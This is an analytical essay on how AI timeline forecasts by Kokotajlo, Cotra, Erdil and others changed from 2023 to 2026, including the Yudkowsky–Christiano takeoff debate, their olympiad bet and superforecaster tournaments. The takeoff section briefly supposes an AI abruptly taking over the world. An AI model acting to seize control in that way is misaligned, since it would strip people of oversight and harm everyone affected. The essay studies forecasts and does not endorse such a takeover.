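One person who received such an offer objected that it amounted to giving up money in expectation to prove their sincerity. They said they had already done this several times and that their other actions should be proof enough. They were willing to consider any bet they could expect to profit from.

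The sceptic can avoid the problem by paying first. For example, the sceptic could pay $1,000 today, and the believer would repay a larger sum only if superintelligence had not arrived by the deadline. A believer who gives a 50% probability of arrival by then expects to gain if the repayment is below $2,000, and a sceptic who gives 6% expects to gain if it is above about $1,064. They could agree on any sum between those figures, although interest would raise both. But the sceptic would be making a loan, and would have to trust the believer to keep enough money to repay a debt that the believer doubts will ever fall due.

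Bets on earlier milestones are easier, because someone can win them while money still matters. Cole, a sceptic, conceded a bet with Kokotajlo about a particular measure of AI progress and asked for his payment details. By then Cole considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he said this measure was not his main reason. He congratulated Kokotajlo on being right and said they had both hoped Kokotajlo would lose.

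### A better version of the exercise

Habryka and Kokotajlo both wanted to develop the six-stage exercise further. The idea from the session was to make it symmetrical. Several participants would each write a concrete sequence of events, and the others would say how each event would change their forecasts. Kokotajlo posted a sketch of an improved version in the comments.

Everyone's figures in the 2023 answers recorded only how they would respond to fast progress. A matching exercise for slow progress would have filled this gap. Erdil had described his median world but had not divided it into dated stages, so Kokotajlo never had to say how far his probability would fall if, for example, agents still lost track of long tasks in 2028.

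Kokotajlo also went on to write much longer scenarios. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he had promised a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like" but had not written it when he left OpenAI in mid-2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write it, with a team that included Eli Lifland, whom RAND's forecasting programme ranked first among its forecasters. They published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The team lists trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback among its sources, in a summary that Manuel, an Effective Altruism Forum user, copied from the scenario's website. In April 2026, Kokotajlo wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the team was spending most of its time on its next big scenario.

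The smaller exercises had also shifted from discussion to writing, which participants found more valuable. A forecaster who must say what happens in each year can't leave the difficult steps vague, but Cotra learned through the discussion that Erdil's 95% depended on a different reading of a single sentence.

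## How far did the stated medians move, and what moved them?

The published session contains no second round of medians, so the only evidence of any movement is in the participants' later statements. Kokotajlo kept his date at 2027 for over a year after the dialogue and then moved it later, while Cotra and Erdil moved theirs earlier. Some of the apparent movement comes from changes in the question, because the participants rarely forecast exactly the same event twice.

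### Kokotajlo's dates

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland listed both men's past medians in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives Kokotajlo's main entries. The waits follow Lifland's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so the wait for November 2023 is slightly less than the four years in the dialogue.

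| Date of statement | Event | Median | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | Machines match human intelligence | About 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | AI brings a "point of no return" | 2030 | 10 |
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 8 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | 4.5 |
| November 2023 | Remote jobs | 2027 | 3.6 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2.5 |
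| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 4.6 |
| January 2026 | AI that matches top experts | December 2030 | 4.9 |

Lifland inferred the first two medians from the 30% and later 40% probability that Kokotajlo had given to the event happening by 2040. By far the largest changes came before the end of 2020, three years before the dialogue. His median then stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. In February 2024, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI within about three years, or by early 2027. The dialogue with Cotra and Erdil did not move his median by a full year.

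Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when he and his team published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that he had postponed his forecast. Lifland objected that 2027 was the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely, while the new figures were medians. A forecaster who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031 has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2031. Some of the newspapers had also mistaken the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median did move later, but by less than three years.

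In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It could do so while still unable to do many other remote jobs, so mid-2028 isn't comparable with the 2027 he gave in the dialogue.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third colleague published in August, made the dates slightly earlier still. The forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The team's earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though some authors left them out in practice. In 2023, Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of at most a year, so the change should affect his dates less than those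 of someone who expected strict regulation.

### A fixed date and a fixed wait

Between December 2022 and January 2025, Kokotajlo's median date didn't change, so the time remaining until it fell from 4.5 years to 2.5. Someone who says "30 years" every year keeps the time remaining constant, but their date moves a year later each time.

Forecasts that recede like this can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant 16% chance of arriving each year, which makes the median wait four years. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still four years away. A fixed date makes more sense if AI has a known distance to cover at a known pace, since the remaining distance shrinks each year. Kokotajlo's compute-based forecast is closer to this second kind.

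Most forecasts fall between the two. As time passes without AGI, the forecaster has to remove the probability assigned to past years, which makes the median date a little later even when progress is exactly as expected. For example, if a lognormal forecast has a median of 13 years and 85% of its probability before year 40, two years without AGI move the median date about nine months later, so it is then 11.8 years away.

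Kokotajlo's median moved much further than that, to a date about 3.4 years later, between November 2023 and January 2026. Only 2.2 years passed in that time, so by his own figures AGI was further away at the start of 2026 than it had been during the dialogue. The stricter definition may explain part of the change, because an AI could replace nearly all remote workers without matching the top experts in every field.

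### Cotra and Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt held slightly shorter timelines than Cotra's when the dialogue took place in 2023. In his January 2025 review of it, a comment on the text by Habryka and colleagues, he put himself about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's "in geometric mean". The geometric mean of their medians, 4 and 13 years, is about 7.2 years, the midpoint in proportional terms. Counted from the date of his comment, this gives a median in early 2032.

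Cotra replied that her timelines had shortened substantially and were now close to Greenblatt's, perhaps slightly longer. She didn't give a number, but a wait of a little over seven years would put her median around 2032, compared with late 2036 in the dialogue. The comparison is loose because she mentioned how hard it is to picture a tenfold increase in research labour, so she may not have been thinking only of remote jobs.

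Her main reason was that one of her own forecasts had failed. Around the time of the dialogue, she started a funding programme for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic, multi-step tasks. The tasks in the benchmarks it funded took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to be halfway to the top scores by the end of 2024 and to reach them during 2026. MATH, an earlier benchmark of mathematics problems, had followed roughly this path. It appeared in January 2021, and AI systems were halfway to the top scores after a year and a half, then close to them about a year later.

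By January 2025, agents seemed likely to reach the top scores on the new benchmarks within months. That would be a year to a year and a half in total, instead of the two to three years she had expected. She was less sure that the results were translating into practical use after only a moderate lag, but she thought so.

If everything between 2023 and automated remote work took half as long as Cotra had expected, her 13 years would become 6.5, close to where she ended up. Erdil had recommended this kind of proportional revision.

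Other readers questioned how strong her evidence was. Cotra had said that agents could do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours, and one of her examples was Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. One reader pointed to government tests in which every model failed all ten attempts at almost all the Cybench tasks that took people longer than 40 minutes. The tests did not include o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model at the time. Someone replied that Cybench's times came from the fastest professional teams in a competition, and that an ordinary security worker might need hours for the same tasks. A third person doubted this. The measured length of a task depends on whom the testers time, so the same score can correspond to 40 minutes of human work or several hours.

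### Erdil's 30 years and 20 years

In early 2025, Erdil commented under the text by Habryka and colleagues that his median estimate of the time until all remote jobs are automated was now 30 years, down from 40. Someone replied to ask whether he meant 2055.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, dated 26 April, Erdil (2025) then gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045. The title of a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from the same month, *AGI is still 30 years away*, suggests 2055, but the episode's introduction attributes "2045+ timelines" to Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. In the interview, Erdil specified that he meant AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely, and Besiroglu said he would take five years or 20% off Erdil's forecast. The host then asked why full automation should take another 30 years.

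The figures don't agree, and the wording doesn't explain why. "Complete automation of remotable jobs" and "full automation of remote work" are nearly the same condition, and both are slightly stricter than the dialogue's 99%, which should make the date later. Erdil may have changed his mind within a few months, or his estimate may never have been precise to within ten years, since he had said in 2023 that his median expressed intuitive betting odds. Besiroglu's remark fits a date between the two figures, because five years is 20% of 25. Erdil's median in the spring of 2025 was therefore between 2045 and 2055, compared with about 2063 in the dialogue.

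His view of the economy seems to have changed more. By April 2025, he and Besiroglu had left Epoch to found Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. They rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. If this growth began in 2045 and energy use kept pace with output, the ten doublings of energy use that Erdil had expected in 2023 to take until 2177 would be complete between 2055 and 2065. Even if energy use grew more slowly than output, the 2177 date would be hard to reconcile with such growth.

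### Benchmarks and reasoning models

Greenblatt said his timelines had shortened because benchmark scores had risen faster than he expected, and because OpenAI's o1 and o3 had shown that reinforcement learning could work at large scale and might scale much further.

Kokotajlo had seen the same results, and in January 2025 he said his views hadn't changed much. Scores on the agent benchmarks he considered important had also beaten his expectations, but new large base models were arriving more slowly than he had expected. There was still no GPT-5, and he had thought pretraining wouldn't run short of data until about the level of GPT-6. Cotra had expected slower progress on agents, so the benchmark results could shift her forecast more. Kokotajlo's median already assumed very fast progress, so good results gave him little reason to move it earlier.

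Erdil agreed that reasoning had improved faster than he expected. Mathematics and revenue had progressed two to three times as fast as he forecast, which would have cut his timeline from 40 years to between 13 and 20. He took off only ten years because coherence and independent action had stayed on trend.

Two people can therefore predict the same benchmark scores and still give very different dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally predicted higher scores than people who expected it later. But the article points out that a person can also have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, and it calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. Someone with Erdil's view would treat even a surprisingly high score as weak evidence that human-level AI is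 near.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon tries to turn benchmark results into a measure that is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

Here β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the task length equals the horizon. If the horizon is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

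The person who asked Erdil about 2055 also raised this measure. They recalled that the horizon had reached 40 minutes and had been doubling about every 200 days. At that rate it would reach an eight-hour working day in about two years. They allowed four years before AI could do a day's coding or research as well as a professional, and were uneasy that the measure requires success only half the time. According to METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the horizon grew much faster than the 200-day rate implied.

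The first reason Kokotajlo listed for revising his published forecast in April 2026 was a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons. Part of the revision therefore came from better measurement of models that were already available.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described time horizons as having "huge weaknesses" for forecasting an automated coder. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need in order to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI will reach a horizon of ten working years more than two years after it reaches one working month, so the forecast date depends heavily on which is required.

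Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months, whereas if every doubling takes four months, it never becomes infinite. It's hard to tell from the existing data which is right, especially now that the best models have reached the end of METR's scale. In May 2026, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

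### Coding speed-ups and revenue

Kokotajlo's team now gives the most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the team tracks how long the quantity (uplift − 1) takes to double:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. They give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The team's full model uses similar inputs but lets the doubling time change. The table counts from August 2026 and shows how the date from the simple formula varies.

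| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

The faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was above the company's long-term trend. Staff may exaggerate, but the doubling time is the same if they always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion. The 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to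 take part.

The past trend depends heavily on the starting value. A January 2025 commenter on the dialogue put the typical productivity gain from AI at 5% to 30%, and called a rise to tenfold within a couple of years somewhat aggressive. If the gain was 5% then and uplift had reached 2 by August 2026, (uplift − 1) doubled every 4.4 months. If the gain was 30%, the doubling time was 11 months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2030 on Kokotajlo's other estimates.

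Revenue had also helped to shorten Erdil's forecast. Kokotajlo's team uses it differently, by extrapolating how much the leading AI company earns as its models improve. That company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so the team currently assumes that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's has grown about tenfold.

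Forecasting a date from revenue requires deciding how much revenue the event implies. A rough calculation from US wages suggests that people worldwide earn about $30 trillion a year for work that could be done remotely. The largest AI companies have a combined revenue of about $100 billion a year. If their revenue triples every year, it will reach $30 trillion in a little over five years. If it grows by 40% a year, it will take 17 years. The same revenue figures can therefore support a date close to Kokotajlo's or one close to Erdil's, depending on how soon growth slows.

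Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date for an automated coder. He had chosen the inputs to each method before calculating the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had made the estimates independently, because one person's general sense of how fast AI is moving can influence all the inputs. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Intuition had also played a large part earlier. In the AI Futures Project's notes, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors explained why Kokotajlo expected the automated coder sooner, and guessed that the biggest reason outside the model was a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was leading.

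The team also compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that AI is advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this.

### Other people's arguments

Some of the changes followed from other people's arguments or views. The clearest example is Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He said his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimate when AI will reach the top score on a research benchmark and then add time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. He added that events such as the slowdown in pretraining had probably made him receptive to it. His move to the end of 2029 accompanied a conversation with Greenblatt, and he said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's account.

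Cotra said she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. She thought they understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and used the latest AI systems much more. She trusted employees of AI companies less, despite their greater experience, because she found them less rigorous about those arguments and because some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

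Greenblatt, who was not a participant, thus had some part in revisions by all three. He also influenced Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast, in which Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's sense that the trend was slower than the surveys implied. When forecasters consult the same person, their dates can converge even if none of them has found new evidence. In 2024, Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributed at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

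The arguments made in the session account for little of the change, since none of the three forecasters later cited one as a reason for changing a median. Cotra's main reason was the speed of progress on benchmarks that hardly existed in November 2023. The dialogue did contribute to Erdil's revision, because it recorded his revenue forecast. Greenblatt later compared that forecast with what companies had earned, and Erdil responded to the comparison.

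### Has the gap narrowed?

| Time | Kokotajlo's wait | Cotra's wait | Erdil's wait | Erdil's as a multiple of Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 4 years | 13 years | 40 years | 10 |
| Early 2025 | 2.5 years | About 7 years | 30 years | 12 |
| April 2025 | 3.2 years | – | 20 years | 6 |

The gaps between the forecasters' medians have narrowed considerably in calendar years. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians were 36 years apart in the dialogue, about 28 in early 2025 and 17 that April. Almost all of this narrowing came from changes in Erdil's median. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Cotra's medians fell from nine years to about five by January 2025, entirely because Cotra's moved.

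The proportions changed less. Cotra's wait was 3.3 times Kokotajlo's in the dialogue and about 2.9 times in January 2025. Erdil's wait was a larger multiple of Kokotajlo's in early 2025 than in 2023, because Kokotajlo's fixed date was getting close. The multiple fell to 6 only when Erdil gave his 20-year figure. If Erdil still held that figure in January 2026, when Kokotajlo moved to December 2030, their medians would have been about 14 years apart and Erdil's wait four times as long.

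## How do other written exchanges on timelines compare?

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with other researchers in a much longer written exchange, held in chatrooms set up by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main opponent on AI progress was Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want. Cotra took part, and Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and Rob Bensinger added comments. They argued more about how suddenly transformative AI would arrive than about when. The two questions are linked, because an abrupt arrival would leave forecasters with few trends to extrapolate.

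### How MIRI ran the 2021 conversations

The participants typed to each other on Discord, a chat service, between early September and late November. MIRI's index lists twelve transcripts and describes them as deliberately raw. Bensinger published them in chronological order in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to the introduction to the first transcript, the editors fixed typos, clarified a few sentences and moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who didn't want to be cited.

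The result is a fuller record than the 2023 dialogue but harder to read. One reader recommended an exchange in the comments to people who found the series long and difficult.

Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the conversations between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky later noticed that he had arrived with points to make, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He worried that this made him look evasive, and thought it would have been better for both to begin by stating their positions. Habryka's 2023 session began that way, with forecasts and guesses about where the others disagreed.

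Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe any of his arguments as his "main" one. He said he argued differently with each opponent because each found different things obvious and doubtful. If he is right, a crux found in one conversation may be specific to the two people who had it.

### Smooth or abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) began their debate on 14 September with "Takeoff Speeds", an essay Christiano had written in 2018. Its test for smooth progress is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% to 4% that Christiano cited for recent years. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI took over abruptly, without a four-year doubling first.

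Christiano argued that whatever the decisive AI system does, earlier systems will have done nearly the same thing more slowly. If one system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have reached that level first. He also expected companies to invest so heavily in AI that nobody could find a large, cheap improvement that everyone else had missed.

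Yudkowsky replied that a technology with 95% of the necessary parts may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the biology behind human intelligence but have built no spaceships. He also compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a 0.2% difference in the design can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, only about one in 22,000 remains after 10,000 generations, whereas if each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

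Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution had not selected them for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every system useful. He accepted that AI would speed up its own development, but expected it to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. At that point AI's capability would double in about a year. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into two years. Christiano's "smooth" scenario therefore also ends very quickly, and much of the dispute is about how much warning people would get.

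They tested these ideas on AlphaGo and its successors, the DeepMind programs that beat the best human players of Go. In the transcript of 20 and 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far the programs had departed from the earlier trend. Christiano first put the lead at five or six years. He then recalculated it with Elo ratings, which measure playing strength:

3,200 points gained since 2012 ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

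The gain had taken about five years, so the programs were about 11 years ahead of schedule. After correcting for extra hardware and other factors, he settled on about ten years.

The larger figure did not change his general view. He said that few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind, so a big laboratory could easily leap ahead. He thought this would be much harder in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky objected that an industry can spend heavily and still neglect the approach that works. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, owed little to the money spent on other kinds of transport.

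In a later transcript, of 22 to 24 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the first flight, and Cotra explained how the example fitted both views. She said that Yudkowsky would match it to the future moment when someone builds AGI, while Christiano would match it to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew attention to modern neural networks. On Christiano's view, AI's first flight had already happened, and the world was in a period like the decades of investment that turned early aeroplanes into airlines.

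Bensinger asked why the history of other technologies mattered. He argued that whether a compact algorithm for human-level reasoning exists is a fact about computer science and doesn't depend on how smoothly bridges have grown longer. Shulman answered that history shows how rarely one idea produces a huge jump, including in computer science. He expected AI progress to accelerate as AI helped with its own development, but thought an exceptional algorithmic leap was unlikely to happen at the same time.

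### The search for a disagreement

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky treated AlphaGo and GPT-3 as vindicating his view without using it to predict what would happen next. He offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but both men expected most measurable trends to continue for the next few years.

| Proposed prediction | Why it didn't lead to a bet |
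|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in a year because of AI | Christiano could win at any time, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world was about to end |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, grows smoothly | Neither would be surprised if it stagnated, and income may not reflect how useful a product is |
| Several AI benchmarks break their trends | Both would extrapolate the same trends, and developers aim at benchmarks, which keeps the trends going |
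| Nvidia's shares do worse than those of other AI-related companies | Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast |

Yudkowsky explained the benchmark problem by imagining how the bet would go. He would point out that AI had been taking less and less time to go from human level to far above it. Christiano would accept the trend and bet that it would continue, and they would then argue about whose view the trend supported.

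Two of Christiano's remarks can still be checked. He was wrong about Nvidia, whose shares rose far more over the next four years than those of the chipmaker TSMC, the comparison he had suggested. He also guessed that Codex might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double annually, which would put it below $80 million after three doublings. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding agent was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. These are different products, but Christiano clearly expected AI coding to earn much less. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this, since he had said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

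Without agreed predictions, Christiano and Yudkowsky had to interpret results after they appeared. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky offered one chart as slight evidence for Christiano's view. He then mentioned a report that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, and said that this, if true, would falsify that view.

### The olympiad forecast

The one clear difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano emerged in the comments under the first debate. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. The IMO is an annual contest for school students with six problems, and solving five is usually enough for gold. Christiano put the chance at about 1%. A commenter noted that Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance of success by 2025 and a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that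 his own probability was at least 16%.

Christiano then looked through the previous ten contests. He judged that a very impressive automatic solver might have won gold in two of them, and that gold would have been tough but possible in four more. He had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold, so he raised his forecast for it to 8%. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

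Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. An AI built before the contest had to win gold within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case problem 3 would count. The two men borrowed from a public challenge but agreed to ignore its rule that developers release the AI openly.

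| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal | 8% | 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Hardest problem solved | 4% | No forecast | No system is known to have met the terms |
| Bronze or silver | About 20% | No forecast | A silver-level score in 2024, but over the time limit |

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems, including number 6, which only five contestants had fully solved. But under the rule for choosing the hardest problem, number 3 counted instead, because it was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. The systems did not solve number 3. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits, exactly enough for gold. Neither model solved number 6, which counted as the hardest.

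People had also bet on the medal in a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano commented there that the biggest confusion was whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or by the end of that year. He preferred the earlier deadline because he had used it in his forecast. The ambiguity didn't matter in the end, since he confirmed that the market should pay out.

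### How much the medal showed

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, which is a Bayes factor of 2, or one bit of evidence. An observer who had trusted them equally would then put two-thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the observer's trust in him would have risen only from 50% to 52%.

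A larger set of predictions could have been a better test. In the comments, Christiano imagined eight questions on which he gave 4% and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of the events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of 2. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. Even eight such questions would therefore leave a good deal of doubt, and the calculation assumes that they are independent, which eight questions about automated mathematics probably wouldn't be.

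One bit may also overstate the evidence. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after winning. A reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano broadly agreed and moved the statement to a footnote. He described the forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem-proving had almost no trend, and about progress in crowded industries, because few people had invested in theorem-proving.

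Other people also expected the medal, for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky's theory. One commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would have given it a probability above 16%. Another gave 30% on intuition alone. A person could believe in smooth progress and still expect the medal if they thought mathematics was easier for AI than Christiano did. After the result came in, one reader said they had lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

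The medal was more informative about dates. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds. It might also raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on steady scaling.

### Cotra and Narayanan in Asterisk

Cotra's exchange with Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. It had no separate moderator, and Cotra did much of the moderating herself, summarising Narayanan's position and proposing observations that might change his mind. Neither gave a median date or a probability.

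Narayanan believes that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. To book travel reliably, for example, an agent has to encounter the failures that occur in real bookings, and developers must wait for that experience to accumulate. Customers may also refuse to be test subjects. When Cotra summarised this view, Narayanan added that AI could learn to handle unusual cases by itself, but would often have to do so inside real organisations.

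He thought the consequences of mistakes explained much of the difference between useful and useless agents. A research assistant that writes a flawed report wastes some time, while a shopping agent that makes a mistake wastes money. He called the difference between what AI can sometimes do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap", and thought it would probably take a long time to close.

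Cotra suspected that the gap came from one or two missing skills. If AI could notice its own errors and learn from few examples, many kinds of unreliability might disappear together. She imagined that ten million practice runs in video games could reduce the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. At one real example a minute, collecting them would take a week instead of 19 years. Narayanan's speed limit therefore depends on how well learning transfers. Cotra's argument with Erdil depended on the same question.

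Narayanan and Cotra were also asking about different moments. Narayanan was thinking about the economy as a whole, where the most cautious professions adopt new technology last. Cotra was thinking about the first place where AI could have explosive effects, which she thought might be inside an AI company. Both could be right if AI transformed its own development within a few years and most workplaces over decades.

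| Observation | How Narayanan said he would respond |
|---|---|
| AI learns a real-world skill, such as planning weddings, almost entirely in a laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment |
| A small team builds a reliable shopping agent that is too slow and costly to sell | "Super convincing", since he expected costs to fall |
| A general assistant that can send emails and book flights works well in 2025 or 2026 | A big shift in his thinking |
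| AI companies let AI lead teams, make purchases and move large sums | Really strong evidence, which would change much of his view |

The two forecasters agreed that these observations would be informative, but the list covers only what would move Narayanan towards Cotra. She never listed results that would move her towards him. If the assistant failed to appear by the end of 2026, for instance, readers would not know how far she should change her mind. The 2023 scenario exercise was similarly one-sided.

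The observations are also open to interpretation. AI companies now rely on AI for most of their coding, which is part of what Cotra described, but people still choose the research problems. Nobody said how much authority over staff or money would be enough.

Narayanan accepted this kind of imprecision deliberately because he thought forecasting questions with clear yes-or-no answers were often too narrow to test what people disagreed about. He proposed comparing whole worldviews instead, by listing several indicators for each and asking people to judge which worldview fitted the evidence better. The olympiad forecast had the problem he described, since hardly anyone agreed on what followed from the result, even though everyone could agree on the result itself. A weakness of his approach is that the judges may disagree for the same reasons as the forecasters.

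Narayanan and Cotra did agree that AI companies should reveal more about how they use AI internally. Narayanan saw this as a way to make sure the public would experience change gradually, and Cotra saw it as a way to find out whether she was right to worry.

### Debates without a live reply

Some of the best-known written arguments about timelines gave the other side less chance to respond. In 2021 Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's biological anchors report in a fictional dialogue, arguing that such methods are useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. Narayanan corrected a misreading when Cotra summarised him, which an invented opponent can't do.

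Holden Karnofsky replied in a separate essay in December. According to MIRI's summary, he said the report was meant as a soft upper limit on the date of AGI and didn't assume AGI would come from current methods. He also thought Hans Moravec's predictions looked good in hindsight. Cotra and Erdil still disagreed about Moravec two years later, so the two essays had not settled the matter.

An older debate, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, had the same limits as the essays. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the debate, which thousands of blog readers followed. Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had supported his view, but this is hard to assess because the two had made so few dated predictions.

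### Exercises that measured changes of mind

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has directly studied whether people change their forecasts after a long discussion, which none of these exchanges recorded. Its studies were mostly about the risk of catastrophe, and only some of the questions were about dates.

The larger one was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI paid participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

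After months of argument, and despite a financial incentive to persuade one another, the two groups had reached little agreement. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The tournament also asked about the olympiad. FRI later reported that the experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025, close to Christiano's 8%, while the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. The experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Yudkowsky's 16% was therefore better than the typical forecast in either group, though he too thought the medal unlikely.

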